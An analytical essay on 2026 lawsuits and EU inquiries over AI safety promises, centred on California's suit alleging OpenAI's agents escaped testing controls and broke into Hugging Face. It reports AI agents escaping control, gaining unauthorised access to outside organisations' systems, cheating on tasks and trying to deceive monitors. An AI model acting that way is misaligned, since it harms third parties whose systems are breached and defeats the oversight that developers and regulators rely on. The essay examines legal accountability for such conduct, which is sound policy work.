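Bonta's suit depends on OpenAI's safety statements more than any other suit so far. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, although it had assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive, and in the complaint he contrasts them with models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors (quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

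The most detailed press account, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), describes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It covers both the misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second, for public nuisance, would let the state act on behalf of businesses and internet users who were at risk, whether or not they had heard any of OpenAI's promises.

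The main press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53, so California doesn't seem to have made a separate claim under it. The state may still rely on SB 53 in its first claim, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The text of SB 53 suggests why Bonta might prefer the older law. A risk is "catastrophic" under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face had no known casualties. The break-in would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that get past a third party's security during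 training or testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta's office disputes part of this, complaining that OpenAI had left "detailed questions" unanswered (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

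Pusateri's point about other labs is more relevant to some claims than to others. If nobody in the industry knew how to contain such agents, OpenAI's precautions may have been reasonable. But a company that can't contain its agents should not tell the public that they are under strict control. The court has not yet ruled on any of this, and it will have to look at exactly what OpenAI said and what the company knew at the time.

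Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta spoke of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK, these are occasions when the company told his office it had lost control of agents during testing. They are not confirmed cyberattacks. When a company's disclosures are used as evidence against it, its lawyers might conclude that it should investigate less and write less down. Compulsory reporting reduces that risk, but SB 53 covers few incidents of this kind. This is a good argument for the amendment OpenAI requested.

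### The European inquiries

On 29 August, less than four weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent two sets of requests (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026)). The first concerned model safety and security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance.

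In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the EU AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The office was asking about OpenAI's break-in and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

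OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to two sets of questions from the European Commission by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

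The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four arguments for applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally, and several objections to them. Pistillo finds the exception for scientific research especially complicated.

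The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers risks that arise while a company develops its models. The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing "in real world conditions". But the drafters were presumably thinking of developers that choose to test a product outside the laboratory, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that got out by accident. If the companies win this argument, the Act will hardly cover the stage at which the incidents of 2026 occurred.

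### The missing risk tiers

A smaller dispute is a better test of whether anyone will enforce a safety framework for its own sake. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, it would place the model in one of three tiers, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

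OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these releases contain no tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog that had earlier accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, counted each release as a breach of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the law let OpenAI choose its own rules and required only that it follow them.

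OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how those practices fit the requirements of particular laws. On this reading, a Critical rating for cybersecurity gives the public the same information as a tier would.

That defence is reasonable for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which the Preparedness Framework covers. It fails for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no such category. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would follow its framework, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results, and a reader can't find one. It is odd that OpenAI left out loss of control in a summer when its own agents had escaped.

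The facts are simpler than in most disputes over AI companies' promises, because anyone can look for the tiers in the three reports without having to interpret an ambiguous sentence or find out what happened during training. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the attorney general had acted on this complaint. Bonta may be looking into it privately, or he may think a larger case against the same company is a better use of his lawyers.

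### What a violation might cost

Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. A fine of $1 million is to that sum what $1 is to $850,000.

It is more useful to compare the penalty with what a company gains from a breach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that skipping an assessment lets a company release a model a week early and that the extra week is worth $20 million. If the state treats the release as one violation and wins the maximum penalty of $1 million, the company is still $19 million better off. If each missing tier counts separately, three releases with four tiers each make 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million, which is still less than the value of one early week. If the company sees only an even chance that the state will sue and win, the expected fine reaches $20 million only after 40 violations at the maximum penalty.

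SB 53's penalties therefore probably matter less than the publicity and the risk of further lawsuits. The penalties may be enough to make a company publish a table it has already drawn up, since that takes almost no effort, but they are far too small to make it delay an important model.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which makes this law look even weaker. But the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation, because the law doesn't define one for every kind of case. The table shows the penalty for the two OpenAI organisations that California has named. The number of incidents comes from Bonta's statement, and the other two counts are made up.

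| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 20 | $100,000 |
| Each known incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each Californian customer who saw a misleading statement | 2 million | $10 billion |

California's courts have sometimes accepted large counts of violations. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each individual communication, such as a brochure. Judges also have to consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, so a penalty of $10 billion is unlikely, but the possibility gives the state far more bargaining power than SB 53 does.

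The European maximum depends on a company's worldwide turnover, not on the number of violations. A company with a hypothetical turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In California, Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. The order on testing may matter more than the money, because it would work much like a safety framework that OpenAI couldn't rewrite by itself.

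### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. This seems to have happened with privacy policies. After regulators began to enforce them, most companies still had one, but many made theirs long and vague and reserved the right to do nearly anything with people's data.

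Anthropic's response to SB 53 seems to fit the same pattern. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, the document Gallagher criticised. The much more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic can depart from it without breaking SB 53's duty to comply.

The detailed policy is still subject to some legal limits. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If Anthropic said publicly that it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it wasn't, California could sue over the statement, and the FTC might be able to too. But Anthropic can now change course openly without a legal penalty.

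Anthropic kept its voluntary policy and added a binding one, so it did not promise less overall either. Two months later it weakened the voluntary policy by dropping its pledge to pause, but SB 53 was probably not the reason, since the company had already put its legal obligations in another document.

OpenAI's two frameworks fit the objection even less well, because the binding one covers loss of control and the voluntary one does not. One possible reason is that SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks a framework must address. European rules may be another. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that the most advanced developers have to address, and the list includes all four of OpenAI's categories. When a law specifies which subjects a company's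 promises must cover, the company can't leave out an awkward one.

A company can still make a weak promise on each subject it must address. A framework with very high thresholds and modest safeguards would satisfy SB 53, provided the company followed it. To prevent that, legislators would have to set a minimum standard themselves, as the AI Act partly does. Enforcing a company's own promises works much better as a check on whether it is telling the truth about its safety work than as a way to improve that work.

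### Harm, new powers or evidence

The American suits all followed serious harm. Florida and the eight other states sued over deaths and injuries, and California sued after the break-in at Hugging Face. Critics had been documenting broken safety promises since 2025, including xAI's release of a model that failed the company's own honesty test, but no authority is known to have sued over any of them.

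New legal powers don't explain the suits. The laws against deceptive and unfair business practices are decades old, and the states could have used them against AI companies in 2023. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is no public sign that California has used it. Party politics doesn't explain much either, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat.

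Anthropic's model also broke into other organisations' systems, but California has not sued Anthropic, so harm alone doesn't fully explain enforcement. Scale may have made the difference. OpenAI had reported more than 80 losses of control, and about 700 of its agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Harm also produces evidence. A company can skip a test without outsiders knowing, but it can't easily hide an attack on another firm, and the resulting investigation may uncover much more. Bonta could call OpenAI's assurances about strict controls deceptive because the agents had got out. The harm and the proof of a broken promise came at the same time, so we can't tell from this example which mattered more to him.

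The European requests over training data are the best evidence that authorities will sometimes act even when no harm has occurred. More than 30 companies had failed to publish a document that the law required, and the AI Office wrote to them within a month of gaining the power to do so. The breach was easy to see, and sending a letter takes little effort. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are just as easy to see, and California has had the power to ask about them since the first of the three releases in June.
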